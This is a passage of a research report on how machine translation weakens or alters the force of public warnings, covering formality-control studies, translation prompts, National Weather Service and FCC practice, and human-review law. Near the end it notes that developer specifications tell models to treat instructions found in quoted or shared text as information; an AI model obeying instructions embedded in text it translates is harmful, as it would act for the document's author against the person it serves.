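Radunovic also tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but without human raters. Nine systems translated one Dutch letter of 197 words, and software compared the results with professional translations. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 84.8 on COMET, GPT-5.2 83.6 and the translation service DeepL 83.3. The differences are too small, and the letter too short, to rank the three. It is also uncertain how well COMET measures force.

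The Covid-19 and pension tests therefore do not show whether the models of 2026 keep the force of a message better than GPT-4o did in 2024, and newer models have come out since. Finding out more would take fairly little work, because Bansal and colleagues have published every translation their systems produced, and the English texts include 99 sentences from public announcements. Speakers of each language could mark which of these are orders in English and check whether they are still orders in translation.

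## Why do models change the register, and how can they be steered?

Software translating "Boil all tap water" into German has to guess between the formal *Sie* and the informal *du*, because the English doesn't indicate which to use. This missing information is the best-tested explanation for changes of register. Other possible causes are the texts that models learn from, training that rewards common wordings, translating one sentence at a time, and training chatbots to please their users. The evidence for these is weaker, and the last is still conjecture.

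### Possible causes

In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) tested the effect of supplying the missing information. They trained an English–German system on film subtitles and tagged some of the English sentences to show whether the German was polite or familiar. They then translated 2,000 subtitles containing "you" or "your" and counted the forms of address in the German output.

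| German version | Familiar | Polite | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 1,047 | 524 | 429 |
| System without a tag | 1,471 | 351 | 178 |
| System with the "polite" tag | 64 | 1,728 | 208 |
| System with the "familiar" tag | 1,831 | 28 | 141 |

The system scored 20.7 out of 100 on BLEU without tags and 23.9 when each tag matched the human translator's choice. The system was otherwise the same, so the gain came from the added information.

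Models also change the register when the source isn't English. The Dutch pension letters addressed readers with the formal *u*, and Azure still switched to the informal *du* in German. Copying the source's form can also be wrong, for example from Swedish into French, because Swedes use the familiar form more widely than the French do.

The subtitle results also show that a system can overuse the more common form. About 70% of the training sentences that Sennrich and colleagues labelled polite or familiar were familiar. The share was similar in the human test translations, at 67%, but the untagged system chose the familiar form in 81% of the cases where it used either one.

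Ordinary training could produce this pattern. Suppose the English gives no clue and 70% of the reference translations use *du*. If the system gives *du* a probability of q, its average penalty in training is

L(q) = −0.7 × log(q) − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.7, so the system learns the true proportion. But when it translates, it normally picks the most likely wording, which is *du* every time. Real sentences contain some clues, which would explain why the figure was 81% and not 100%. The same effect could apply to signal words. If most training texts translate "warning" as *advertencia*, a system will tend to use it in tornado alerts too, whatever the Weather Service prefers. This is an inference from how training works, and testing it would require training the same system on several reference translations per sentence.

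The instructions given to translators matter too. Nishimwe and colleagues examined four social media projects, and the two that differed most agreed on only five of twelve points of style. A model trained on either project's translations would learn that project's style as the correct one.

Merx and colleagues suggest that large language models, which learn from far more than subtitles, default to the formal written style of their training text. To check part of this idea, they gave Google's Gemma-3-27B English sentences to translate with no description of the situation and counted how often it used the formal "you" or its equivalent.

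| Type of text | German | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about a topic | 11% | 3% | 66% | 1% | 0% | 68% | 37% |
| Call centre | 78% | 56% | 95% | 29% | 29% | 95% | 70% |

So models aren't always too formal. Of the two, call-centre messages are closer to what a utility writes to its customers, and in those the model's Italian and Dutch were mostly familiar. The researchers also found that the more formal a language's default was, the worse the model's translations of social media posts suited their readers, with a rank correlation of −0.96 across the seven languages. For news, where a formal style is normal, the correlation was almost zero (−0.07). This supports the idea that the default matters, but it doesn't show that training text caused the default, because nobody compared models trained on different texts.

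A letter may mix two forms of address because it was translated sentence by sentence. Merx and colleagues tested whether giving models the surrounding paragraph helps. It raised accuracy from 47% to 67.5% on a test of grammatical gender in which only the previous sentence revealed whether a person was a man or a woman. It did much less for register. Gemma's suitability score fell by 2.3 points out of 100 when it translated one marked sentence within a paragraph, and rose by 0.3 when it translated all the sentences as a numbered list. The newer GPT-5.4 gained almost three points from either method. All these scores rate sentences individually, so they don't measure whether a whole notice addresses its reader consistently.

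In preference training, people or other models compare a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give more of the kind they prefer. If raters like courteous, balanced answers, the model might carry that style into its translations and soften an order, though this is conjecture. A good test would be to translate the same warnings with one model before and after preference training. The 2016 subtitle system had no such training and still overused the most common form, so a uniform style can arise without it.

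### Formality settings

Researchers proposed politeness options for rule-based translation software in the 1990s, and the company SYSTRAN later adopted them. Sennrich and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of written rules. Their software labelled each German sentence in the training data as familiar if it contained a familiar pronoun or a plain imperative, polite if it contained *Sie*, and neutral if it contained neither. They then added the matching tag to half of the English sentences paired with familiar or polite German ones. They also added random tags to half of the neutral ones, so that the system would learn to ignore the tag when a sentence addressed nobody.

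A user could choose a polite or familiar tag for a whole document. "Give me the telephone!" became *Geben Sie mir das Telefon!* with the polite tag and *Gib mir das Telefon!* with the familiar tag, but both are still orders. The system sometimes overrode the tag when the English contained a strong clue to the register. For example, "You foolish boy" became *Du dummer Junge* even with the polite tag.

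*FAME-MT Dataset* (Wiśniewski, Rostek and Nowakowski, 2024) describes later methods for controlling formality. Researchers used three levels of formality for French into English in 2017 and for English into Japanese in 2019. In 2021, others added a list of numbers representing formality to each word's internal representation, instead of adding a tag to the sentence. All these methods needed examples with known formality, which were scarce outside a few languages.

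The dataset CoCoA-MT, published in 2022, pairs English sentences with a formal and an informal translation in languages including German, Spanish, Hindi and Japanese, and marks the phrases that make each one formal or informal. It has only about 1,000 examples per language, but a system that already translates well can learn from a small number. The organisers of IWSLT, a conference on spoken-language translation, used the dataset that year for a shared task, in which teams built systems for the same test. A second round in 2023 added Korean and Vietnamese.

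One entry came from the makers of *Sockeye 3* (2022), software for building translation systems. They further trained an ordinary system on the pairs, with a prefix on each English sentence stating the formality, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary translations. BLEU changed by less than a point in German, Spanish, Hindi and Japanese, so the added training did little harm to general quality. *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that a system trained on both versions of a sentence, rather than just one, produced formal and informal outputs that needed fewer edits to turn one into the other. This is useful for warnings, where changing the form of address should leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

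*FAME-MT* was much larger, with 11.2 million translations covering 112 pairs of European languages. Wiśniewski and colleagues trained a classifier to sort them by formality. It was over 99% accurate in German and Dutch but only 79% in Polish, where speakers often drop the pronoun and the verb ending shows the formality. Pronouns were the strongest sign of formality in languages with a formal "you". Because the classifier relied on little else, early versions labelled almost every sentence formal or informal, even those that addressed nobody, until the researchers added neutral examples.

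### Stating the audience and purpose

Merx and colleagues used CoCoA-MT to compare prompts that name a register with prompts that describe the situation in ordinary words. Gemma-3-27B produced the right form in 95% of scorable cases when asked directly for a formal or informal register, and in 93% when given only a description of the situation.

They reached 93% only after replacing one description, a public discussion forum between strangers, which they had expected to produce formal language. Gemma used formal German in only 7% of those cases, but formal Hindi in 90%. Germans commonly use *du* with strangers online, so the model's informal German may have been correct. This is an argument for describing the situation when an agency doesn't know the local convention, and for having a native speaker check the result.

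In the main experiment, from June 2026, models received one to three sentences of instructions about the setting, audience and tone. They translated 504 English sentences from eight kinds of text, including conversations, stories and how-to texts, into the five languages of the rating study, which included French and Javanese. A model judge then scored each translation's suitability out of 100.

| Model | Average score without instruction | With instruction |
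|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.6 | 91.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.2 | 97.4 |

The number before the "B" in a model's name is roughly its size in billions of parameters. Gains of a similar size appeared with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and with GPT-5.4. In a further test on more than 50 languages, Gemma-3-27B improved in all but one, by about 17 points on average. Five example translations similar to the sentence being translated helped much less than an instruction, adding 2.9 points for the 12B model compared with 11.1.

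Instructions that describe audience and tone will probably improve a water utility's notices less than they improve conversation. With them, the 27B model's scores rose 16.5 points on conversation but only 2.5 on how-to texts, and in the larger test, scores on news barely rose. Models already tend to translate boil-water notices in the plain, fairly formal style of the originals, so there is less register to correct. The scores are also weak evidence of whether translations keep a warning's force, because the instructions didn't identify orders or forecasts.

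The instructions may have made the translations somewhat less accurate. When the judge could see the instructions, it rated the French translations made with them 2.4 points higher for meaning than those made without. When it couldn't, it rated them 2.3 points lower. For Khmer, the difference went from 1.2 points higher to 3.4 points lower. The judge may have counted legitimate adaptations as errors, and nobody checked its ratings against people's in this test. An agency should still check the facts again after adding instructions.

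The smallest model failed in a more obvious way. With an instruction, 45.5% of its Javanese outputs were in the wrong language or weren't translations at all, compared with 7% without one. It often wrote Indonesian, and sometimes it answered a question instead of translating it. Additional training on the 27B model's translations cut the failures to 4%. Agencies that run small models on their own computers, for instance because the internet may fail in a disaster, should therefore test the instruction as well as the model.

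Different languages also need different briefs. Merx and colleagues split the instructions into descriptions of the situation ("a conversation between two friends") and directions about style ("use casual language"). In Indonesian, the description alone produced 86% of the gain from the full instruction. In Javanese it produced 42%, while the directions alone produced 79%. The model was apparently worse at matching style to situation in Javanese. Yamoah, Agyapong and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result for Akuapem Twi, a language of Ghana, in *An Elicitation-Matrix Approach to Pragmatic Context Modeling in Low-Resource Machine Translation*. Translations were most accurate when people had labelled the social context of each sentence, and these labels mattered more than the size of the model.

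A model can also write its own brief. When Gemma-4-31B described the setting and audience from the English paragraph before translating, it achieved 80% of the gain from the researchers' instructions. This could work for register, but it is a poor way to specify force, because a model that misreads "We expect" as a commitment would put that mistake in the brief and then follow it.

### Stronger instructions in Japanese

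*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested how much detail is useful in a translation prompt. Employees of a large technology company wrote five fictional emails from a worker to a supervisor in American English, such as a request for more time and a refusal to attend an event. GPT-4.5 translated them into Japanese with three prompts. The basic prompt only asked for a translation. The audience prompt told the model to act as a business translator, said that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, natural tone. The etiquette prompt added rules about titles, set phrases, honorifics, indirectness and apologies.

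Two researchers coded the wording of the emails, and 50 Japanese speakers rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7, imagining that they were the supervisor.

| | English original | Basic prompt | Audience prompt | Etiquette prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensifiers, such as "terribly" sorry | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecating phrases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Supervisor's job title or role | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
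| Suitable tone (average rating) | – | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Willingness to do what the email asks | – | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

The etiquette prompt produced the most Japanese-looking emails, but readers rated them barely higher than those from the audience prompt. The difference in tone was 0.11 of a point, which could easily be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from no improvement to about a quarter of a point. *Prompting for Pragmatics* (2026), the journal version of the study, calls this a threshold effect, in which further rules change the text without significantly raising the ratings once the prompt has described the recipient. The basic translations already scored above 5 out of 7, so there was limited room to improve.

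With the etiquette prompt, the model also changed a fact. The English writer asked for two more days because a colleague hadn't yet updated a dashboard. The prompt had asked for humility, and the model added 私の確認不足 (*watashi no kakunin-busoku*, "my failure to check properly") to the Japanese version, so the writer took the blame for the colleague's delay. A utility that asked for "a humble, respectful tone" could similarly end up apologising for contamination it hadn't caused, or admitting to a mistake it would dispute.

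The etiquette rules suit an employee asking a favour, but an evacuation order needs nearly the opposite. The rules call for indirect phrasing and apologies, whereas Chiba Prefecture's tsunami scripts are polite but direct. An agency shouldn't reuse a prompt about Japanese business manners to translate warnings into Japanese.

Other Japanese results are less encouraging about prompting in general. *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation* (Fong and Hayashi, March 2026) tested adding instructions about context, formality and culture to prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. For business conversations translated into Japanese, the plain prompt did best. Its output was usable in 92% of cases, compared with 72% for the prompt that combined all the instructions. Some individual lines improved, including their honorifics, but similar problems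 remained elsewhere in the same conversation. The main scores came from COMET, which gave a lower score to at least one better translation, but that doesn't explain the unusable output. GPT-4.5 handled long prompts much better, so model size probably matters too.

### A brief for the boil-water notice

The notice needs a brief that says what each sentence does as well as how it should sound. Here is one for the Spanish version:

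> Translate the whole notice below into Spanish. A city water utility in Texas is writing to households it serves, many of them of Mexican origin. The readers are adults the utility doesn't know, and they need to act today.
>
> Use plain, official Spanish that a parent with little schooling can follow. Address one reader as *usted* throughout.
>
> The first sentence is an order and the second is a prohibition, and neither should read as advice. The third is a forecast. Don't turn it into a promise or a hope, and don't imply that it tells readers when they may stop boiling.
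>
> Keep "one minute", "infants" and "Thursday". If Spanish would force you to be more exact about Thursday than the English is, tell us instead of choosing. Don't add apologies, reasons or reassurance.

The opening describes the situation and the next paragraph gives directions about style, because the model may need both in some languages. The ban on additions guards against the kind of invented fault that GPT-4.5 put into the Japanese email. Sending the whole notice at once may help the model keep the form of address consistent, and naming *usted* means the model doesn't have to guess it.

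Kayano and Sugawara recommend giving human reviewers the same specification as the model, so the paragraph about orders and forecasts can also serve as a checklist. They also list optional items, such as approved terminology, legal requirements and length limits. The specification for a tornado alert would have to name the Spanish signal word, and one for a text message would need a character limit and an instruction to put the action first.

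For German, the utility would replace *usted* with *Sie*. For Japanese, it would say that *-te kudasai* is acceptable because official orders normally end that way. For Javanese, someone who knows the speech levels should choose one, because a description of the situation may not be enough. The utility can then reuse that choice in every notice.

Nobody has tested this brief, and the part about force is the least certain. A prompt describing the features of good warnings improved GPT-4o's translation of an earthquake leaflet but still left "drop" ambiguous in Chinese. A reasonable first test would be to translate the notice with and without the brief's third paragraph and ask Spanish readers which version they would take as an order.

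A formality setting alone would fix much less. This is what it does to the features of a warning that carry force:

| Feature | Effect of a formality setting | What the brief has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Word for "you" and verb ending | sets them, usually correctly | which form, if the agency knows |
| "Must", "should" and "may" | none intended | which sentences are orders, advice or permission |
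| "We expect" and "likely" | none intended | how certain the agency is |
| "Watch" and "warning" | none intended | the official term |
| Japanese and Korean command endings | may change how stern the order sounds | which ending the authority normally uses |
| Capitals, boxes and word order | none intended | what the reader must see first |

The usual accuracy score for formality also misses these losses. It counts only translations that contain one of the marked formal or informal phrases, which in Merx and colleagues' test were 81% of the Dutch translations but only 39% of the Japanese ones. *Es ist ratsam, das Leitungswasser abzukochen* ("It is advisable to boil the tap water") doesn't address anyone, so it could be left out of the score. *Sie sollten das Leitungswasser abkochen* ("You should boil the tap water") would count as a success because it uses the formal *Sie*, even though it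 turns the utility's order into advice.

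## How do public agencies use machine translation, and who answers for its errors?

A utility could write a brief for every notice, but two US federal agencies have chosen other methods. The National Weather Service adapted a translation model using its own past translations. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, had translators write whole alerts in advance, with a few blanks to fill in.

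### A hurricane advisory on its way into Spanish

Forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, used to translate each public hurricane advisory by hand, which took 45 minutes to an hour. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues describe how the Weather Service automated this work, first with a Google product and then with LILT's software in a nine-month pilot.

The pilot began with pairs of English and Spanish texts from the 2017 to 2020 hurricane seasons. For a later model meant for Spanish speakers across the country, LILT's linguists reviewed about 44,000 sentences from San Juan and removed more than 9,000 instances of inconsistent phrasing, outdated terms and similar faults. They also wrote about 200 artificial sentences with interchangeable days, temperatures and wind speeds.

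Specialists then drew up a list of terms that the model must use. San Juan's word for "thunderstorm" was *tronada*, but Cuban and Mexican colleagues didn't recognise it, so the list has *tormenta* or *tormenta eléctrica*. The team chose words that people from different countries would understand, but it doesn't report testing how urgent they sounded. A weak signal word on the list will recur in every alert.

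When a forecaster issues an advisory in English, software reformats the text and sends it to LILT for translation. If a sentence exactly matches one that a person has already checked, the system inserts the stored translation, and the model translates the rest. If a reviewer has checked "Take shelter now", its translation keeps whatever force the reviewer gave it, but "Take shelter immediately" may get a new translation. If the reviewer approved a weak translation, the system will reuse it every time the sentence appears.

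In the pilot, a forecaster in San Juan had an hour to edit the Spanish text before the system sent it out automatically. The model adjusted the rest of a sentence after each correction and learned from the finished text. For urgent warnings, or at offices where nobody speaks Spanish, the Weather Service can skip the editing and publish the model's output directly.

| Text | Translation by hand | With the model, 2022 | With the model, 2023 |
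|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical Weather Outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 2–3 minutes |
| Public hurricane advisory | 45–60 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 5–7 minutes |

The match between the model's word predictions and the forecasters' final text rose from an estimated 65% before adaptation to 99% in 2023. This is good evidence that forecasters had little left to change in these repetitive texts. It is weaker evidence of quality, because people who start from a fluent draft may accept wording they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The match rate also doesn't separately measure whether the translation keeps the force of the original.

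The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* gives the AI's translation time as five to seven minutes, but according to the programme, that is how long a forecaster takes when working with the AI. The software alone needs about one minute, according to the federal auditors whom MeriTalk quotes. Human review of a hurricane advisory therefore takes a few minutes if a bilingual forecaster is on shift. The larger problem is staffing, since few offices have someone who can check Vietnamese overnight.

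The system covers Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. The Weather Service lists ten priority languages, each spoken by at least 200,000 people in the US who speak English less than very well. The system does not cover six of them, including Arabic, Korean and Somali. Auditors say it takes about three months to train a model for a new language, but Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues warn that some Indigenous and Alaska Native languages are mainly oral and have too little text to train on.

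### The 2025 lapse and the auditors' findings

LILT's contract expired at the end of March 2025, and on 1 April the Weather Service announced that it had paused automatic translation. Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025) reports that the agency announced a new contract on 24 April and expected to resume the service by the 28th. Meanwhile, an expert in MSU Denver's *Lives at risk without translated storm and fire alerts, experts warn* predicted that local offices would go back to translating by hand, which would be slower and give short-staffed teams more work.

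The lapse came a month after President Trump declared English the official language of the United States. The agency told Ayvazyan and colleagues only that the contract had lapsed. But according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026), the Weather Service requested no money for the project for fiscal year 2026 because it was waiting for guidance on the order. The new contract is worth about $600,000 a year, down from about $1 million. The contract also ruled out work on further languages before April 2026 and limited improvements to the existing models.

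In January 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weather Safety* (2026) that the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of forecast offices were taking part in the programme in December 2025. The Weather Service had not set measurable goals, worked out what resources it needed or updated its long-term plan. GAO recommended that it do all three, and the Weather Service's parent body agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

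These findings are about planning, not translation quality. Measurable goals could still cover whether translations keep the force of the original, for example by setting a minimum share of orders that Spanish readers must recognise as orders. Otherwise the agency may count only languages, offices and minutes.

GAO also found that state and local authorities sent most of their phone alerts in English only between December 2019 and December 2024. The programme can't fill this gap, because those alerts can include evacuation orders that the Weather Service doesn't issue.

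### Phone alerts written in advance

The Weather Service sends its own phone alerts in English and Spanish. For the Spanish, it uses templates instead of AI because phone carriers don't support every Spanish character, and the templates avoid the missing ones. This can limit the choice of commands, since many formal ones, such as *resguárdese* ("take shelter"), have an accent. A writer who can't use the *á* might choose *busque refugio* instead.

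The FCC has adopted a much larger set of templates, published in the Federal Register. They cover 18 types of alert, including tornadoes, fires, earthquakes and contaminated water, in English and the 13 next most common languages in the country, with videos in American Sign Language. Phones will store the templates and show the one that matches the owner's language setting, followed by the English. Participating carriers have until June 12, 2028 to comply, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Sets Compliance Deadline for Remaining Multilingual* (2026). If a phone is set to a language without a template, such as Somali, it will show the FCC's English version.

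An agency sending an alert can fill in its name, the place, the time and a web link. These details stay untranslated because the FCC found that translating them was technically infeasible and could cause confusion, especially in languages written from right to left. A Vietnamese speaker could therefore get a fluent warning with key street names or the word "Thursday" in English.

Everything else in the template is fixed, including how strongly it urges people to act. The fire template reads "Evacuate your family and pets now". Officials in Berkeley, California, objected that an "evacuation warning" in their state means prepare to evacuate. The FCC replied that, under the state's definition, people who need extra time or have pets or livestock should leave now. It also declined to match the stronger "evacuation order", since officials may want to urge people to leave when no legal order exists.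 The template is therefore unsuitable in any language when officials want most residents only to prepare.

The boil-water template would also change the utility's notice from the start of this report. The template has no place for the sentence "We expect the supply to be safe again by Thursday." The utility could only enter Thursday in the time field, so residents would read that the alert "is in effect until" Thursday. The FCC defines this field as the time when the emergency is *expected* to end, but residents won't see that definition. Some might stop boiling their water on Thursday without waiting for news, as they might after reading the mistranslation that promised safe water. The FCC is still considering an all-clear template, so the utility couldn't use one to tell them whether the water was safe.

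The template also says to boil water for three minutes, whereas the EPA's notice says one. Three minutes is safer, but the utility can't change the template to match its own notices.

### How the FCC checked its translations

A professional translation company wrote the templates. The FCC then published them for comment and heard from native speakers, language teachers and community organisations. It chose formal verb forms over informal ones and rejected changes that made the alerts longer or altered their meaning. The FCC doesn't describe any test of how urgent the translations sounded or whether readers recognised an order as an order. It came closest with sign language, where commenters asked for facial expressions that suit urgent, lifesaving information. The FCC had a certified Deaf interpreter sign the final versions.

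Comparing the printed templates with the English shows what this process missed. The last column gives a literal reading of each translation.

| English template | Translation in the Federal Register | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A BOIL WATER ALERT | German: *ABKOCHGEBOT* | order to boil |
| A BOIL WATER ALERT | Haitian Creole: *KONSÈY POU BOUYI DLO* | advice to boil water |
| A TORNADO EMERGENCY | French: *RISQUE DE TORNADE* | tornado risk |
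| Do not attempt to travel | French: *Évitez de vous déplacer* | avoid travelling |
| Do not attempt to travel | Italian: *Si esortano gli utenti a non mettersi in viaggio* | users are urged not to set out |
| Hold On (in an earthquake) | Portuguese: *aguarde* | wait |
| Do NOT go outside if the wind calms! | Italian: *NON recarsi all'aperto fino a quando il vento non si sarà calmato!* | do NOT go outside until the wind has calmed |

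The Italian wind warning has the most dangerous error. The English describes the eye of a hurricane, where the wind drops for a while and then returns at full strength. The Italian implies that people may go out during the lull, although the next sentence warns of sudden gusts after calm periods. This and the Portuguese "wait" are errors of accuracy, while most of the others change the force of the message. For instance, the boil-water headline is an order in German and advice in Haitian Creole, though the instructions below it are commands in both.

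The FCC received no comments on the Italian or Portuguese templates and treated that as a reason to adopt them with only minor changes. People did comment on the French template, but it still uses "avoid" for a prohibition on travel. Native speakers haven't rated how forceful these phrases sound, and some may be firmer in context than a literal reading suggests.

In the printed Spanish templates, the tornado warning and the tornado emergency have the same headline, *UNA EMERGENCIA POR TORNADO*, and the two flash flood alerts also share a headline. The Spanish tornado warning says that a tornado has been detected, which the English templates say only in the emergency. The rules refer carriers to a separate file on the FCC's website, so this may be a printing error that never reaches phones. For hurricanes and thunderstorms, the templates translate "warning" as *advertencia*, which the Weather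 Service uses for an advisory. A resident could get an *advertencia* on the phone and an *aviso* on the Weather Service's website for the same hurricane.

### Rewriting the original

Agencies can avoid some errors by writing English that translates well. Ayvazyan and colleagues found that this works for several very different languages at once. They say that with two years to build a system like the Weather Service's, they would put most of the effort into how technical writers draft messages.

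The FCC simplified some of its warnings, replacing "flying debris" with "flying objects" and "substantial shelter" with "sturdy shelter". It also changed "Urgently complete efforts to protect life and property" in the hurricane alert to "Take steps to protect life and property", which is simpler but less urgent. The Spanish and French versions follow the new wording, while the Haitian Creole still begins with *Prese* ("hurry"). Whoever simplifies a warning should therefore check that it still conveys enough urgency before anyone translates it.

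For the messages discussed so far, a writer could make the force explicit:

| Original | Easier to translate |
|---|---|
| The vaccine is not required. | You can choose whether to get the vaccine. We recommend that you get it. |
| We expect the supply to be safe again by Thursday. | Keep boiling your water until we tell you to stop. We think that will be on Thursday, but it could be later. |
| Drop, cover and hold on. | Get down on your hands and knees. Crawl under a strong table. Hold on to a table leg. |

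The new versions are longer, which is a serious drawback in a phone alert limited to 360 characters. They also don't guarantee a good translation. The FCC had already replaced a phrase about "the calm of the hurricane eye" with the plain "if the wind calms", and the Italian translation was still wrong.

Agencies can combine rewriting with templates, human revision and community relays, who pass messages on in their own words. Ayvazyan and colleagues suggest choosing among these methods by risk and available time, as hospitals do in triage. An earthquake leaflet can wait for careful review. Tornado warnings are too urgent for that, but someone can review their standard sentences before the storm season.

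Canada sorted messages in a similar way from 1977 to 2001, when its Météo system translated weather reports between English and French. The reports were useful for only about six hours. According to an early account, Météo translated about 80% of the material and passed the rest to people. It worked from written rules, so a sentence that the rules didn't cover could go to a translator. A modern model will produce something fluent for almost any sentence, so an agency needs another way to decide which translations a person should see.

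### When the law requires a human reviewer

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health-care law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The 2024 regulations that implement it require a hospital, clinic or health department that uses machine translation to have a qualified human translator review the result if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions would clearly need this review, and a page about vaccination probably would too.

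The regulations are unusual in mentioning tone. They define a qualified translator as someone who can translate accurately and preserve the tone, sentiment and emotional level of the original. A reviewer who notices that "must" has become "should" therefore has good grounds to correct it, even if the medical facts are right.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the regulations that concerned gender identity, but the requirement to review machine translations still stood at the end of that year. The government has reissued these regulations under three successive presidents, in 2016, 2020 and 2024, so health agencies need to check the current text.

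Other federal policy favours more automation. In a July 2025 memo, the Justice Department told agencies to cut "non-essential" multilingual services and use AI to make translation cheaper, Nextgov reports. The memo couldn't repeal a regulation, so hospitals still had to follow the review rule. But Section 1557 doesn't apply to the Weather Service's warnings or to most water utilities. A Texas hospital would need a qualified translator to check its advice on giving patients safe water, but the utility that contaminated the supply could publish machine translations without review.

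### Who is responsible?

Each arrangement leaves the wording to different people.

| Arrangement | Who decides how firm the wording is | Who reads the translation before residents do |
|---|---|---|
| Weather Service, with review | a forecaster, starting from the model's draft | the same forecaster |
| Weather Service, direct release | the model, and whoever approved the stored sentences | nobody |
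| FCC template | the FCC and its translators | translators and volunteers, years earlier |
| Health text under Section 1557 | the agency and its reviewer | a qualified translator |
| Community relay | the relay | the relay, but usually nobody at the agency |

Ayvazyan and colleagues argue that the more an agency automates, the harder it is to say who is at fault. They discussed this with their students in Spain, where floods had killed people around Valencia in 2024 after late and vague warnings. One student pointed out that courts were investigating the people who wrote and sent those warnings. The student said that if ChatGPT had done this alone, the only person to blame would be whoever wrote the prompt. The researchers conclude that a person should revise such messages, in part so that somebody takes responsibility for them.

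The Weather Service's disclaimer tells readers that the translation may contain errors, that the agency can't guarantee its accuracy, and that "the English text is always the authorized version". The disclaimer is honest, but the readers who most need the translation can't check the English. If a direct translation turns an order into advice, the disclaimer leaves them with the risk.

But an agency can automate translation without hiding who is responsible. After the Virginia vaccine mistranslation, people knew to complain to the health department, which changed the page. Human sign-off doesn't guarantee a better text either. Most of the Spanish students who revised the earthquake leaflet missed its "doorway" error, and professional translators produced the Italian wind warning. It is useful for the public to have a reviewer to hold to account, but the agency still has to check whether reviewers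 notice when a translation changes the force of a message.

Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most US emergency agencies bar staff from using generative AI, but that experts think many use it anyway. In October 2026 a county emergency manager in Alabama published an AI-made graphic about Hurricane Isaias that showed the winds incorrectly. A machine translation could easily contain similar errors, and a ban makes staff less likely to ask a colleague to check it.

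Outside companies' software can also change a message after an agency publishes it. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted correct Spanish about *marejada ciclónica* ("storm surge"), but Facebook automatically translated the term into English as "cyclonic dizziness" in a post that carried the agency's name.

The main objection to calls for human review is that having no translation may be worse. An estimated 26 million people in the United States have limited English, and a tornado warning delayed for review may come too late to help them. Some communities also trust a machine more than an interpreter they don't know, according to Ayvazyan and colleagues. Nobody has measured how many people ignored a warning during the four weeks without translations in 2025, so the harm from missing translations is as uncertain as the harm from translation errors.

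The reply is strongest for short, urgent messages made of standard sentences, where arriving in time matters more than a small loss of force. It is much weaker for text that stays up for years. The government of Victoria, in Australia, had no official translations of its earthquake instructions in October 2024, although it had plenty of time to commission and check them. The Paducah weather office was also not rushed by a storm when it published its safety page with the *reloj* mistake.

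For warnings that can't wait, an agency can still name an official to approve the term list and stock sentences, have native speakers check how forceful the sentences sound, and publish the official's contact details beside the disclaimer. The model would still translate unfamiliar sentences without review, but the public could ask the official about the most common orders.

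## Should register count as an alignment target?

Agencies can choose their terms and write careful translation briefs, but the companies that train language models determine how those models translate without a brief. An alignment target is a property, such as honesty, that developers train and test a model for because people want models to behave that way. If register were a target, developers would treat turning orders into advice as a fault in the model's conduct, like flattery, as well as a fault in its Vietnamese.

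People who discuss "register" or "tone" in this context often mean force too. The case for making force an alignment target is much stronger than the case for the other features these terms cover.

### What developers have published

OpenAI (2025) trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Care includes following relevant professional norms, which could cover those of translators. But none of the five is a rule about translation, so a model would have to derive one from them.

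According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance, and style is now supposed to follow users' preferences more closely. That makes sense in a chat, where the user is also the reader, but when a utility translates a notice, the readers are thousands of other people.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the "style" deleted from the spec included instructions to be kind and to love humanity, which he considers more than style. The same disagreement could arise over the strength of an order in translation. If it is style, it depends on preference, but if it is part of what the sender means, it falls under faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach.

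Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) gives the example of the company's model, Claude, translating for one of two people in a conversation. The person who asked for the translation is a "principal", meaning that Claude should follow their instructions and act on their behalf. The other person is not a principal, but Claude should still be honest and considerate towards them. The example shows whom Claude works for when translating, but not how firmly it should translate a word like "must".

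The principal is therefore whoever asks for the translation, whether that is a utility translating its own notice or a resident pasting the same notice into a chatbot. The resident wants to know what the utility told people to do, which is also what the utility wants to convey, so for an ordinary notice the answer should be the same.

OpenAI gives quoted text no authority over the model, and Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions in a shared document as information. A model translating "Boil all tap water" should therefore convey the order without trying to carry it out. Neither rule specifies how strong the order should be in the translation.

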